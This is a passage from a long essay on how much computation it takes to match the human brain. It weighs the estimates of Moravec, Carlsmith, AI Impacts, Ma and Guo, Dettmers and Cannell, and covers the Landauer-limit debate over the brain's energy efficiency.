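Moravec applied this method to the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that begins to process what we see. About a million of its cells, called ganglion cells, send signals to the brain through the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each one reports edges or movement in a small patch of the scene. His experience with robot vision suggested that detecting an edge or a movement takes about 100 calculations, and people can distinguish about ten separate images per second:

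10⁶ cells × 100 calculations × 10 times per second = 10⁹ calculations per second.

By Moravec's figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this to 100,000 to reach his total of 10¹⁴.

The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate the path of a moving object, for example, and signal that an expected flash hasn't come. Later researchers trained neural networks to predict the spikes of real ganglion cells. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this for salamanders, and their predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, against a ceiling of about 0.8 set by the cells' own variability. In 2017 Batty and colleagues had predicted about 80% of the explainable variation in primate cells. Carlsmith estimates that these networks use about 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000 calculations. His totals for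 the whole brain depend on how he scales them up:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | From Moravec's estimate | From the salamander network | From the primate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ times | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Mass | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ times | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ times | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

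The range covers eight orders of magnitude, and even the compute needed per cell is uncertain. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict one cell, but only about 10% more to predict 2,500 cells, because the predictions share most of the computation. The compute per cell could therefore differ by a factor of about 2,000, and nobody knows how much computation could be shared in a model of a million cells. The retina is also more specialised than the rest of the brain and probably changes less with experience. Moravec thought it might do more computation for its size than average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival.

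In a shorter article, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith sets out a similar calculation for the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures per second. Carlsmith then has to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation the classifier would need to equal a person. His middle guesses are 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and 100 times the computation:

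10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Other guesses widen the range, which then runs from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. This is close to the mechanistic range, but Carlsmith calls his guesses "very made-up", so the agreement is weak support. The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and the classifiers of the time sorted pictures into only about 1,000 categories and made mistakes no person would make. For these reasons, he trusts the functional method less than the mechanistic one.

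### Counting messages

A computer's arithmetic circuits sit idle when data reaches them too slowly. The communication method therefore starts from how fast the brain moves information. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the best-known estimate of this kind. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a score from a test for supercomputers. The computer builds a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges, and searches outward from one point. The score is the number of edges it follows each second.

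A brain can't take the test, but AI Impacts treated each synapse as a link and each spike arriving there as one traversal:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, held the record in November 2014 with 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, concluded that the brain was between one and 30 times as powerful as Sequoia. Matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and Grace expected the price to fall to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

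AI Impacts also found that eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the same ratio held for the brain, its TEPS would correspond to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano reached a much lower figure by comparing the brain's communication with that of a V100 GPU. He thought the GPU's communication was at least as good, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith reports both estimates but did not check them.

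The AI Impacts estimate multiplies synapses by firing rate, which gives the same count of synaptic events that Carlsmith uses, although AI Impacts regarded its approach as relatively independent of estimates based on computation. The only new factor is the ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, which reflects how engineers build supercomputers and is poor evidence about how much arithmetic a brain needs. The TEPS count is more useful as a warning that moving data could take substantial resources even if arithmetic takes few. It is only a rough guide to those resources, because each point in the test network has about 32 links and a neuron has thousands.

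### Carlsmith's conclusion and the free memory it assumes

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. The 10²¹ figure is close to a ceiling he derives from the brain's energy supply, and to a 2015 estimate by the AI researcher Tim Dettmers, who included computation in dendrites.

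With 8-bit numbers, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about 6% of what one Rubin GPU can do. The top of the mechanistic range, 10¹⁷, would take six Rubins and cost about $20 an hour, well below an engineer's wage, while 10²¹ would take about 57,000 Rubins and cost $200,000 an hour. But Carlsmith suggests 8 bits only for synapses. If the whole calculation needed 32-bit numbers, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would cost about $2,700 an hour.

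All these figures are for arithmetic alone. Carlsmith assumes that the machine has as much memory as it needs and can move data fast enough to keep every arithmetic circuit busy. He warns against inferring from his figures that any particular computer could match a person, and he recognizes that arithmetic often isn't the main constraint in brain modelling. Memory was a constraint when Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the neuron model in the table, ran a large brain simulation. Storing the strengths of all its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

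The assumption is especially optimistic for a budget based on spikes. If a chip does only one addition when a spike arrives, it may have to fetch a stored number from memory for every addition. It could then run far too slowly even with plenty of FLOP/s.

### A much higher total from 2025

In December 2025, Byrnes still used Carlsmith's count for his upper limit. A few months earlier, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) had given much higher totals, from 86 petaFLOP/s (8.6 × 10¹⁶) to 6.24 exaFLOP/s (6.24 × 10¹⁸). The highest is about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

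Ma and Guo model the brain as small balls of connected neurons that store information in repeating patterns of spikes. They get the highest total by estimating that these patterns can store about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes. They assume the brain processes all of this data every 50 milliseconds, and count one operation for every three 64-bit numbers.

The storage figure isn't credible. To get it, Ma and Guo treat two patterns as different if their timing differs by the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which they take as the physical limit. Their own simulations used time steps of a hundredth of a millisecond. Noise in the brain shifts the timing of spikes by vastly more than the Planck time, so no neuron could detect such small differences, and the brain couldn't use them to store information.

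They defend the total by calculating that it would take at least 2.37 watts under Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. This is less than the roughly 3 watts they allow for the brain's computing and communication. But any smaller total would also pass this test, so the result doesn't support this total in particular.

Ma and Guo get the lower total from a more ordinary calculation. They multiply 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike, about one for each synapse, and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, which gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That firing rate is the fastest possible given the brief pause a neuron needs after each spike, and the formula assumes every neuron fires at that rate all the time. Lennie's 2003 paper, which they cite for the brain's 3 watts, showed that even 1.8 spikes per second would be too many. With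 Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, their formula gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as his own count at one FLOP per synaptic event.

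## The view that silicon will fall far short of the brain

Tim Dettmers thinks the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith estimates. Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, knows GPUs in detail from his best-known work, which gets large neural networks to run with fewer bits per number. In 2015 he put the brain at 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and said the true figure must be higher. He later argued, relying more on physics, that chips have almost stopped improving and will never come close to the brain.

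### A neuron as a small neural network

Dettmers's 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, compares each neuron to a convolutional network, a type of neural network that recognises images. The network slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image, multiplying the pixels by the filter's numbers at each position and adding up the results. Dettmers thinks something similar happens as electric charge spreads through a neuron's dendrites. Enough charge in one branch sets off a dendritic spike, which boosts the neighbouring branches. He compares this to the step where a convolutional network keeps only the strongest response in each part of the image.

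On this model, imitating a neuron means applying a filter that covers all its branches to the signals from all its synapses, over a short stretch of time. For the whole brain, Dettmers gets:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The brain has 86 billion neurons, and he assumes that each fires 200 times a second on average. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses and 50 dendrites, and each dendrite has five branches. The other two fives are the number of time steps, which he counts once for the synapses and once for the branches. He based this number on vision. People need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, and he chose five to keep the calculation simple.

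Dettmers calls the total a lower bound because the model omits many processes. Including the signals that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites might alone nearly double the total. He also leaves out computation in the axon's endings and in dendritic spines, direct electrical connections between neurons, glia, and the proteins and genes that change how a cell responds. He omits learning too, because nobody knows how the brain does it.

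The estimate could be too high despite its omissions, because several of the figures it includes look much too high. It assumes that the average neuron spikes 200 times a second, but Lennie calculates that the energy supply limits it to fewer than two. It also assumes 50 dendrites per neuron, but elsewhere in the post Dettmers gives the adult brain about 300 billion dendrites, which is three or four per neuron.

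Dettmers also chose a computationally demanding method, convolution. Brain simulations usually follow the spread of charge with Euler's method, which solves an equation in small steps. Dettmers accepts that Euler's method is very efficient and accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He preferred convolution because researchers know how to train it, so that a network can form something like memories. That is a reasonable way to design an AI system, but it doesn't show that the brain's work requires this much arithmetic.

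### Fifty thousand times too high

In *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"* (2021), Byrnes explained that the multiplication implies that, at each moment, a program would have to pair every synapse on a neuron with every branch on the same neuron, then do a separate calculation for each combination of their last five time steps. He found three things wrong with this.

Most synapses are far from most branches, so a program doesn't need to calculate the effect of each synapse on each branch. A distant branch is affected only by a summary of activity elsewhere, such as whether another dendrite is spiking. A program can process each synapse once and then combine the results branch by branch, so an estimate of the computation required should add the numbers of synapses and branches rather than multiply them. This is the same idea as Amodei's argument about trees.

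The program also doesn't need to go back over the past, because a simulated neuron can store a few numbers that describe its present state and update them at each step. Similarly, if you know the current water level in a leaking bath and the flow from the tap, you can work out what the level will be a moment later.

Finally, at a typical moment, most synapses have received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds, and Byrnes thinks skipping them saves about another factor of ten.

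| Correction | Dettmers's count | Corrected count | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add synapses and branches | 10,000 × 250 = 2,500,000 | 10,000 + 250 = 10,250 | about 240 times |
| Store the neuron's present state | 5 × 5 = 25 | about 1 | about 25 times |
| Skip silent synapses | all of them | about one in ten | about 10 times |

Together these come to about 60,000, close to Byrnes's rough figure of 50,000. He asked readers not to divide 10²¹ by 50,000 and call the result his estimate, because he was only criticising Dettmers's number. He had no estimate of his own at the time and deferred to Carlsmith. In December 2025 he added that he no longer agreed with many details in the opening of his post but was more confident than ever in this criticism.

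The division still helps show where the two approaches differ. It gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range because the corrected formula is nearly the same as his. The formula counts 8.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive about 20 spikes a second, and even that rate is more than ten times Lennie's limit. Most of Dettmers's total therefore comes from pairing every synapse with every branch, and dendritic spikes alone don't explain it.

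The effect is greatest in the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. Dettmers gives each of these cells 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites with ten branches each. There are only about 100 million of them, roughly one neuron in 900, but his method assigns them

10⁸ × 200 × (100,000 × 5) × (10 × 1,000 × 5) = 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s,

or nearly half his total for the brain. Byrnes's three corrections would reduce this to about 2 × 10¹⁴.

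None of this deals with the proteins and genes that Dettmers left out. Byrnes thinks people can build a brain-like AI without understanding all of that machinery, though he admits he has only intuitions for this, not a rigorous argument.

Dettmers's conclusion also requires a lower limit on the brain's computing power, and simulating neurons gives only an upper limit. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that a lower limit would come from the reverse experiment, in which a person simulates a computer by hand. That limit is far too low to rule out any modern machine.

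Dettmers had anticipated the reply that better algorithms will need less computation, and he called it arrogant. He argued that we can hardly claim to do better than the brain when we don't know how it learns, and that evolution must have optimised brains heavily because they use so much energy. He saw some truth in the comparison with aircraft, which fly well without copying birds, but asked how anyone would know which of the brain's details to leave out. That's a fair question, but many of those details may be workarounds for slow cells.

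### Heat, distance and memory

Around 2020, Dettmers said in a comment on the forum LessWrong that human-level AI would be physically impossible on any classical (non-quantum) computer. Engineers can't make parts smaller than atoms, and defects increase as parts shrink. A chip can shed only so much heat per square centimetre, and fast on-chip memory gets slower as it gets bigger. He expected the industry to reach all these limits within a couple of years, with room for perhaps a hundredfold improvement in total.

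He thought adding more chips would help only up to a point. Signals can't travel faster than light, and connections between chips become a worse obstacle as a cluster grows, so beyond some size a larger cluster does less work. He said doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled the time to train a network. Designs that divide a network into separate parts might gain another factor of 10 to 100, but he thought this would be nowhere near enough.

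The brain avoids these problems by packing its parts far more densely than chips can. A silicon structure as dense as the brain would overheat. He argued that even with perfect cooling, no factory could make it, since memory chips with just a few extra layers were barely worth producing. Growing a brain from living cells wouldn't work either, because engineers would have to understand and control it protein by protein.

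These limits make a silicon brain the size of a head look very unlikely, but the tests of feasibility don't require one. A data centre can spread its heat over a large building. The speed of light is no obstacle to thinking at human speed either. In optical fibre, a signal crosses a kilometre in about five millionths of a second, while a neuron's spike lasts 200 times as long. Only the difficulty of moving enough data between so many chips remains from the argument.

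Dettmers centred his December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, on that point. He wrote that useful computation has to bring distant information to one place and combine it there. Smaller transistors make combining data much more efficient but help less with moving it, which he says takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. His example is a processor's caches, small memories that hold data close to the arithmetic circuits. They all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data is farther away. Most of a modern chip's area is already memory. He says engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 570 times Rubin's 8-bit rate, but it would be useless because no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

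Dettmers argues that brains are at a physical limit too. He says that a primate's average calorie intake predicts its number of neurons with 99% accuracy. Cooking let our ancestors get enough energy from their food to support larger brains. He argues that a pregnant woman now has to feed two brains, and her gut couldn't absorb enough nutrients if they were any bigger. He concludes that human intelligence can't go further and that digital computers are close to a similar limit.

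Even if he is right about pregnancy, the comparison doesn't support his conclusion, because a limit on food applies only to animals, and electricity for a machine is cheap.

### Have GPUs stopped improving?

The essay's boldest claim about hardware is that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, Dettmers says, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once. They moved from 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, then to 8 and 4, and added faster memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. He thinks 4 bits is about as low as precision can usefully go. Engineers can still improve how they connect GPUs in a rack, but he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

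Nvidia's V100 is a good test because it came out in 2017, just before the supposed peak. It performs about 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers, and Carlsmith gave its price as about $10,000 in 2020. The table compares it with Rubin at the estimated price of $55,000.

| Precision | V100, FLOP/s per dollar | Rubin, FLOP/s per dollar | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁹ | 1.6 times |
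| 16-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 7 times |
| 8-bit on Rubin, 16-bit on the V100 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 32 times |

Dettmers is right that much of the progress came from lower precision, and nobody can keep halving the number of bits. But the 16-bit row contradicts the claim that performance per cost peaked in 2018. A sevenfold gain means a doubling every two to three years, depending on whether we count from 2017 or 2020. The comparison covers only two chips, and their prices include Nvidia's profit, which has little to do with physical limits.

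Comparing Rubin with the RTX 4090 gives Dettmers more support. At its 2022 launch price, the gaming card offered more 32-, 16- and 8-bit arithmetic per dollar than Rubin does. Data-centre customers pay extra for memory and fast connections, which fits his view that moving data is now the expensive part.

The computer scientist John Hennessy described chip progress as slowing but continuing in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a talk at Stanford in January 2026. The time between generations of chip technology is growing, and the industry gave up its shared roadmap about ten years ago because it had become too hard to follow. Hennessy's slides show demand for computation growing fourfold each year, about twice as fast as GPUs improve. On those figures, companies have to buy many more chips each year to keep up, even though the chips are improving.

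### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at Together AI, published a reply within a week. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of his essay, the best training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model for customers often uses less than 10%. Fu expects better software, chips designed together with that software, and training with 4-bit numbers to recover much of the unused capacity. He also calls the models of 2025 lagging indicators of the hardware, because companies had trained them on older chips and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to produce a model.

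Fu's figures limit his own argument. A training run that uses 20% of its chips' capacity can become at most five times faster by using them fully, and a model that runs at 5% can gain at most a factor of 20. These are one-off gains. Dettmers could also reply that the circuits are idle because data reaches them too slowly, which is the problem he describes. Whether software can fix this depends on how much of the data movement is necessary. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x* that designing the model, its software and the chip together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That can exceed Fu's limit because it changes how much work the model needs, as well as how busy the chips are.

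Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*. They still disagreed about hardware, but they agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Both were enthusiastic about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Fu said agents could now help with writing GPU software, one of the hardest kinds of programming. Dettmers, who is sceptical about how far AI can go but not about whether it works, advised people to use agents or be left behind. An AI model had already written more than 95% of his *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation.

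### The forecasts at the end of 2026

In 2015 Dettmers calculated that the speed of the fastest supercomputer would have to double 21 times to reach 10²¹ FLOP/s. The machine reached 5.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on a test that, like most real programs, involves moving a lot of data. He estimated that supercomputers would reach 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2037, 2053 or 2078, depending on the rate of growth, and thought 2078 might be quite accurate.

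Dettmers's dates were far too late for the arithmetic that neural networks use. About 61,000 Rubins peak at 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Sustaining that rate at Fu's 20% utilisation would take about 307,000 of them and 770 megawatts. Companies are now building on this scale. The forum writer Vladimir Nesov described a gigawatt-scale expansion in 2026 based on Google's own AI chips. But Dettmers's test used 64-bit numbers, and his dates could still prove right by that measure.

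His 2020 forecast of a hundredfold improvement has held up better, at least for single chips. Rubin is 40 times as fast as the V100 with 16-bit numbers, and 175 times as fast if Rubin uses 8-bit numbers. If he was right, the next few generations of chips should bring very little further improvement.

In the December 2025 essay, Dettmers gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" before larger models became physically infeasible. He also suspected that progress in AI was levelling off. It didn't level off in 2026. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum forecast, treats the step from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to its Mythos 5 as a substantial gain in intelligence.

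Dettmers's deadline for scaling hasn't fully passed, but it looks too early. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that the American data centres planned for 2027 were largely certain to go ahead. The 2028 plans were less secure, and their biggest single risk was a long freeze on permits in Texas, which has nothing to do with the physics of chips. The forum forecast expects scaling to continue until 2031, though the gain from 2028 to 2031 may be only two-thirds of the gain from 2026 to 2028. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, another forum discussion, projects that models will have 200 to 400 times more computation by 2031, or as little as a third of that if investment is a bubble. It also warns that developers may run out of text to train on before then. These projections come from enthusiasts, but even they agree with Dettmers that the current pace can't last.

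In a 2026 interview, *The best model for your team?*, Dettmers repeated that efficiency gains within a single GPU were exhausted and those from connecting GPUs were quickly running out. He expected the price of using AI models to fall a little further and then perhaps rise, because demand would outgrow the supply of chips. The higher rents for older Nvidia processors are consistent with that.

### Copying a brain and doing its work

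Dettmers's case is strongest against a detailed copy of the brain. If a copy needed 10²¹ FLOP/s at 20% utilisation, it would cost over $1 million an hour to run on Rubin GPUs. A government could run one as an experiment, but it would be too expensive to use for ordinary work. Each additional biological process it had to include would raise the cost. If GPUs stopped improving, it might remain too expensive.

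His conclusion about whether chips can do the brain's tasks depends heavily on what he means by human-level AI. In the LessWrong comment, he required a system that makes no silly mistakes and answers every problem as a competent person would. He said he would largely agree with a colleague's much less pessimistic forecast if the system only had to solve problems better than people on average. In the 2025 essay, he adds physical work to the definition and says the obstacle there is the cost of collecting data about the physical world, a problem that faster chips wouldn't solve. With this definition, he can believe that AGI will never happen and also that agents should write more than 90% of all code and text.

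An end to GPU progress would matter only if the brain's tasks needed much more computing power than today's hardware provides. At the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a machine that used 20% of its peak arithmetic would need about 29 Rubins and cost $100 an hour, somewhat more than an engineer. At 5%, it would need 114 and cost $400. A few more years of ordinary improvement would bring those prices down to an engineer's wage, so Dettmers's warnings about moving data matter most at this end of the range. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, a single Rubin would do even at 6% utilisation.

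## The view that the brain is close to the best a machine can do with its energy

Jacob Cannell agrees with Dettmers that moving data takes most of the resources in computing and that chips have little room left to improve, but he thinks chips can match the brain. In *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), he argues that brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, that the wiring uses most of their energy, and that the brain's wiring uses no more than about ten times the minimum possible energy. If he is right, machines won't do the brain's work with much less energy than the brain uses, and they will come close to the brain's efficiency only by becoming more like brains.

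Cannell was arguing against Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the physical limit of energy efficiency. A gap that large would leave room for perhaps two decades of hardware progress after machines caught up with people, and AIs that designed their own chips might make that progress much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, there would be little room for such progress.

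### The least energy it takes to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information always takes a minimum amount of energy, now known as the Landauer limit. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) records a physicist's explanation of why. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The total entropy, or disorder, of a computer and its surroundings can't fall, so the surroundings have to take up the entropy that the bit loses. Temperature is the exchange rate, the energy needed to push a unit of entropy into the surroundings. For one bit, the energy is

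*k* × *T* × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. The brain sheds its heat through the blood and skull, so *T* is body temperature, 310 K. A watt is one joule per second, so a brain that used all 20 watts to erase bits could erase about 7 × 10²¹ per second.

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith uses this figure to look for an upper bound on FLOP/s, an approach he calls the limit method. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses at least eight bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's energy could therefore do about 10²¹ such operations per second. Other assumptions about the energy each FLOP requires give other upper bounds. Some are based on ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. The brain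 uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second.

| Assumed minimum for one FLOP | Highest FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| 1 bit erased | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 8 bits erased (two 8-bit numbers in, one out) | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| 1 molecule of ATP | about 10²⁰ |
| 10 molecules of ATP, Paul Christiano's minimum | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 512 bits erased, as in efficient designs for an 8-bit digital multiplier | 10¹⁹ |

These ceilings cast doubt on very high estimates of the brain's computation. Dettmers called his estimate of 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s a lower bound. Even at the Landauer limit, that much 8-bit arithmetic would take about 26 watts, more than the whole brain uses.

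But the brain may not do anything like a FLOP, so the limit doesn't strictly bound the computing power needed to match it. In Carlsmith's bridge analogy, erased bits are like mortar. The amount of mortar in the old bridge shows how many bricks are enough only if that bridge is made of brick. A steel bridge could contain very little mortar. Similarly, a computation can in principle take many steps and erase almost nothing if each step is reversible, meaning the machine keeps enough information to run it backwards.

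Physicists disagree about how much energy reversible computing could save. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert objects that a machine has to erase its stored records before it can be reused, which cancels the savings. Riedel isn't convinced, because the intermediate results of most interesting computations take far more memory than the inputs and outputs.

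The brain shows little sign of computing this way. A typical spike in the cortex releases at least 10¹⁰ times as much energy as the Landauer limit for one bit. The physicists Riedel and Wolpert both accept 10²² erasures per second as a rough cap and expect the brain to be far below it. Riedel points out that the brain uses much of its energy to keep cells alive, and that some cells use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Wolpert has found that ribosomes, which build proteins, come within a factor of about 100 of the limit. He expects neurons to be much less efficient, but says he doesn't know.

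Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He relies mostly on evidence that the brain's parts waste energy, and less on Landauer's principle itself.

### Cannell's calculation

Cannell thinks the Landauer limit is far too low for a reliable computer. Heat jostles the particles that hold a bit, and a weakly held bit flips by accident. A bit held with 0.02 electronvolts of energy, about the Landauer limit, is wrong nearly half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong about one time in 100. He puts the energy for fast, reliable switching at about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), some 50 times the limit.

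He then pictures a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which receives the bit and passes it on. The smallest useful tile is about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy. If every tile uses 1 electronvolt, the wire needs about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit over a millimetre. Weaker signals with error correction would take about 10 femtojoules. Wires on real chips use between 10 and 100 femtojoules over the same distance, and Cannell takes the match as strong support for his model.

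For the brain, he estimates about a million kilometres of nerve fibre, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying 10 bits per second on average:

10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

The minimum would be about 0.1 watts with slower or less reliable signals. Cannell says estimates of the power the brain's wiring actually uses are near this range or within a factor of ten of it.

The length is plausible, since AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain* gives around 330,000 kilometres for the small granule cells of the cerebellum alone. Cannell's data rate looks high. At Christiano's rough estimate of 10 bits per spike, it requires the average neuron to fire once a second, which is at the top of Carlsmith's range. If the average neuron fired once every ten seconds, it would carry 1 bit per second, and the brain would be ten times further from the minimum.

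Cannell gets a similar figure for synapses. He treats a synaptic event as an 8-bit multiplication in which the size of an electric current represents a number. Because the number of charged particles in the current varies by chance, it takes about 100,000 of them to represent a number with 8-bit precision. He notes that a similar number of ions cross the membrane when a real synapse receives a signal. By his figures, one multiplication needs about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second need 0.1 to 1 watt.

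The transistors in a GPU do fairly well by the same standard. Cannell estimated that those of 2021 used 10 to 100 times the practical minimum. The greater waste comes from fetching data, because a GPU keeps the strengths of a network's connections in memory chips about 3 centimetres (3 × 10⁷ nanometres) away. For a network the size of the brain, it would have to move about 10¹⁵ bits over that distance at every step:

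10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹⁹ × 3 × 10⁷ = 3,000 joules per step, or 300 kilowatts at 100 steps per second.

A synapse stores its strength where it uses it, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel. There are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than synapses.

A group of GPUs can reduce the waste by running many copies of the same mind and sharing each fetch from memory among them. Cannell thought about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 minds this way, using a kilowatt or less per mind. He expected that reaching about 10 watts, his figure for the brain's power, would require neuromorphic chips, which keep memory beside the computing units as the brain does.

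He also thinks the brain is slow because this saves energy. A machine with the brain's efficiency that uses 10 watts at 1,000 cycles per second would need 10 kilowatts at a million cycles per second and 10 megawatts at a billion. A data centre can get rid of that much heat, which would be too much for a head. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 10-kilowatt machine would think 1,000 times faster than a person for $1 of electricity an hour. Machines could therefore be much faster than people even if the brain is near the limit of energy efficiency.

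Cannell's argument is about the energy needed to run a network like the brain's. He sets aside the efficiency of the methods people learn, such as how a physicist works out a new theory, and accepts that brains are probably very inefficient at multiplying large numbers. If a good program for thought needs far fewer operations than the brain performs, as Byrnes suspects, it could use far less energy than a brain-like network would on the same chips.

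### Does a wire have to waste energy?

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) argued that Cannell had confused the energy used to hold a bit with the energy a machine must lose when it erases the bit. A machine can use 1 electronvolt to hold a bit reliably and recover most of that energy afterwards. Physics requires it to lose only 0.02 electronvolts, the Landauer limit.

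The same distinction applies to multiplication. Cannell's minimum for the analogue method is about 6,000 electronvolts. A digital circuit only has to discard two 8-bit numbers, which takes 0.32 electronvolts at 0.02 per bit. That figure is optimistic, because practical circuits also erase bits along the way. But at the same rate, even the 512 erasures in Carlsmith's table take only about 10 electronvolts, 600 times less than Cannell's minimum.

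Moving a bit doesn't have to use energy. The critic's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using any. Light and superconductors can also carry signals with very little loss. Cannell had already rejected both as impractical inside a chip, because light's wavelength is about 1,000 times too long and superconductors need extreme cold. The critic replied that these are engineering problems that future inventors might solve, and that appealing to thermodynamics makes them sound permanent.

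Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit, and that almost nobody is working on the alternatives. He agreed that he should state this restriction more carefully. It narrows his claim considerably, but critics also challenged the claim for ordinary wires.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The announcement drew more than 100 comments, and the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* named four winners. One of them, Byrnes, rejected the idea that a wire is a row of tiles copying a bit from one to the next. He imagined a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, with a voltage that rises over a tenth of a billionth of a second. A signal crosses the wire so quickly that the voltage rises everywhere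 on it at almost the same time. No part of the wire ever holds an old bit that the next one has to overwrite, so Landauer's argument doesn't apply to each nanometre of wire.

Another entrant calculated the losses in a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. If 1 watt goes in at one end, 0.906 watts turn into heat on the way, and the cable can in theory carry 160 billion bits per second:

0.906 ÷ (160 × 10⁹ bits × 10⁵ millimetres) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

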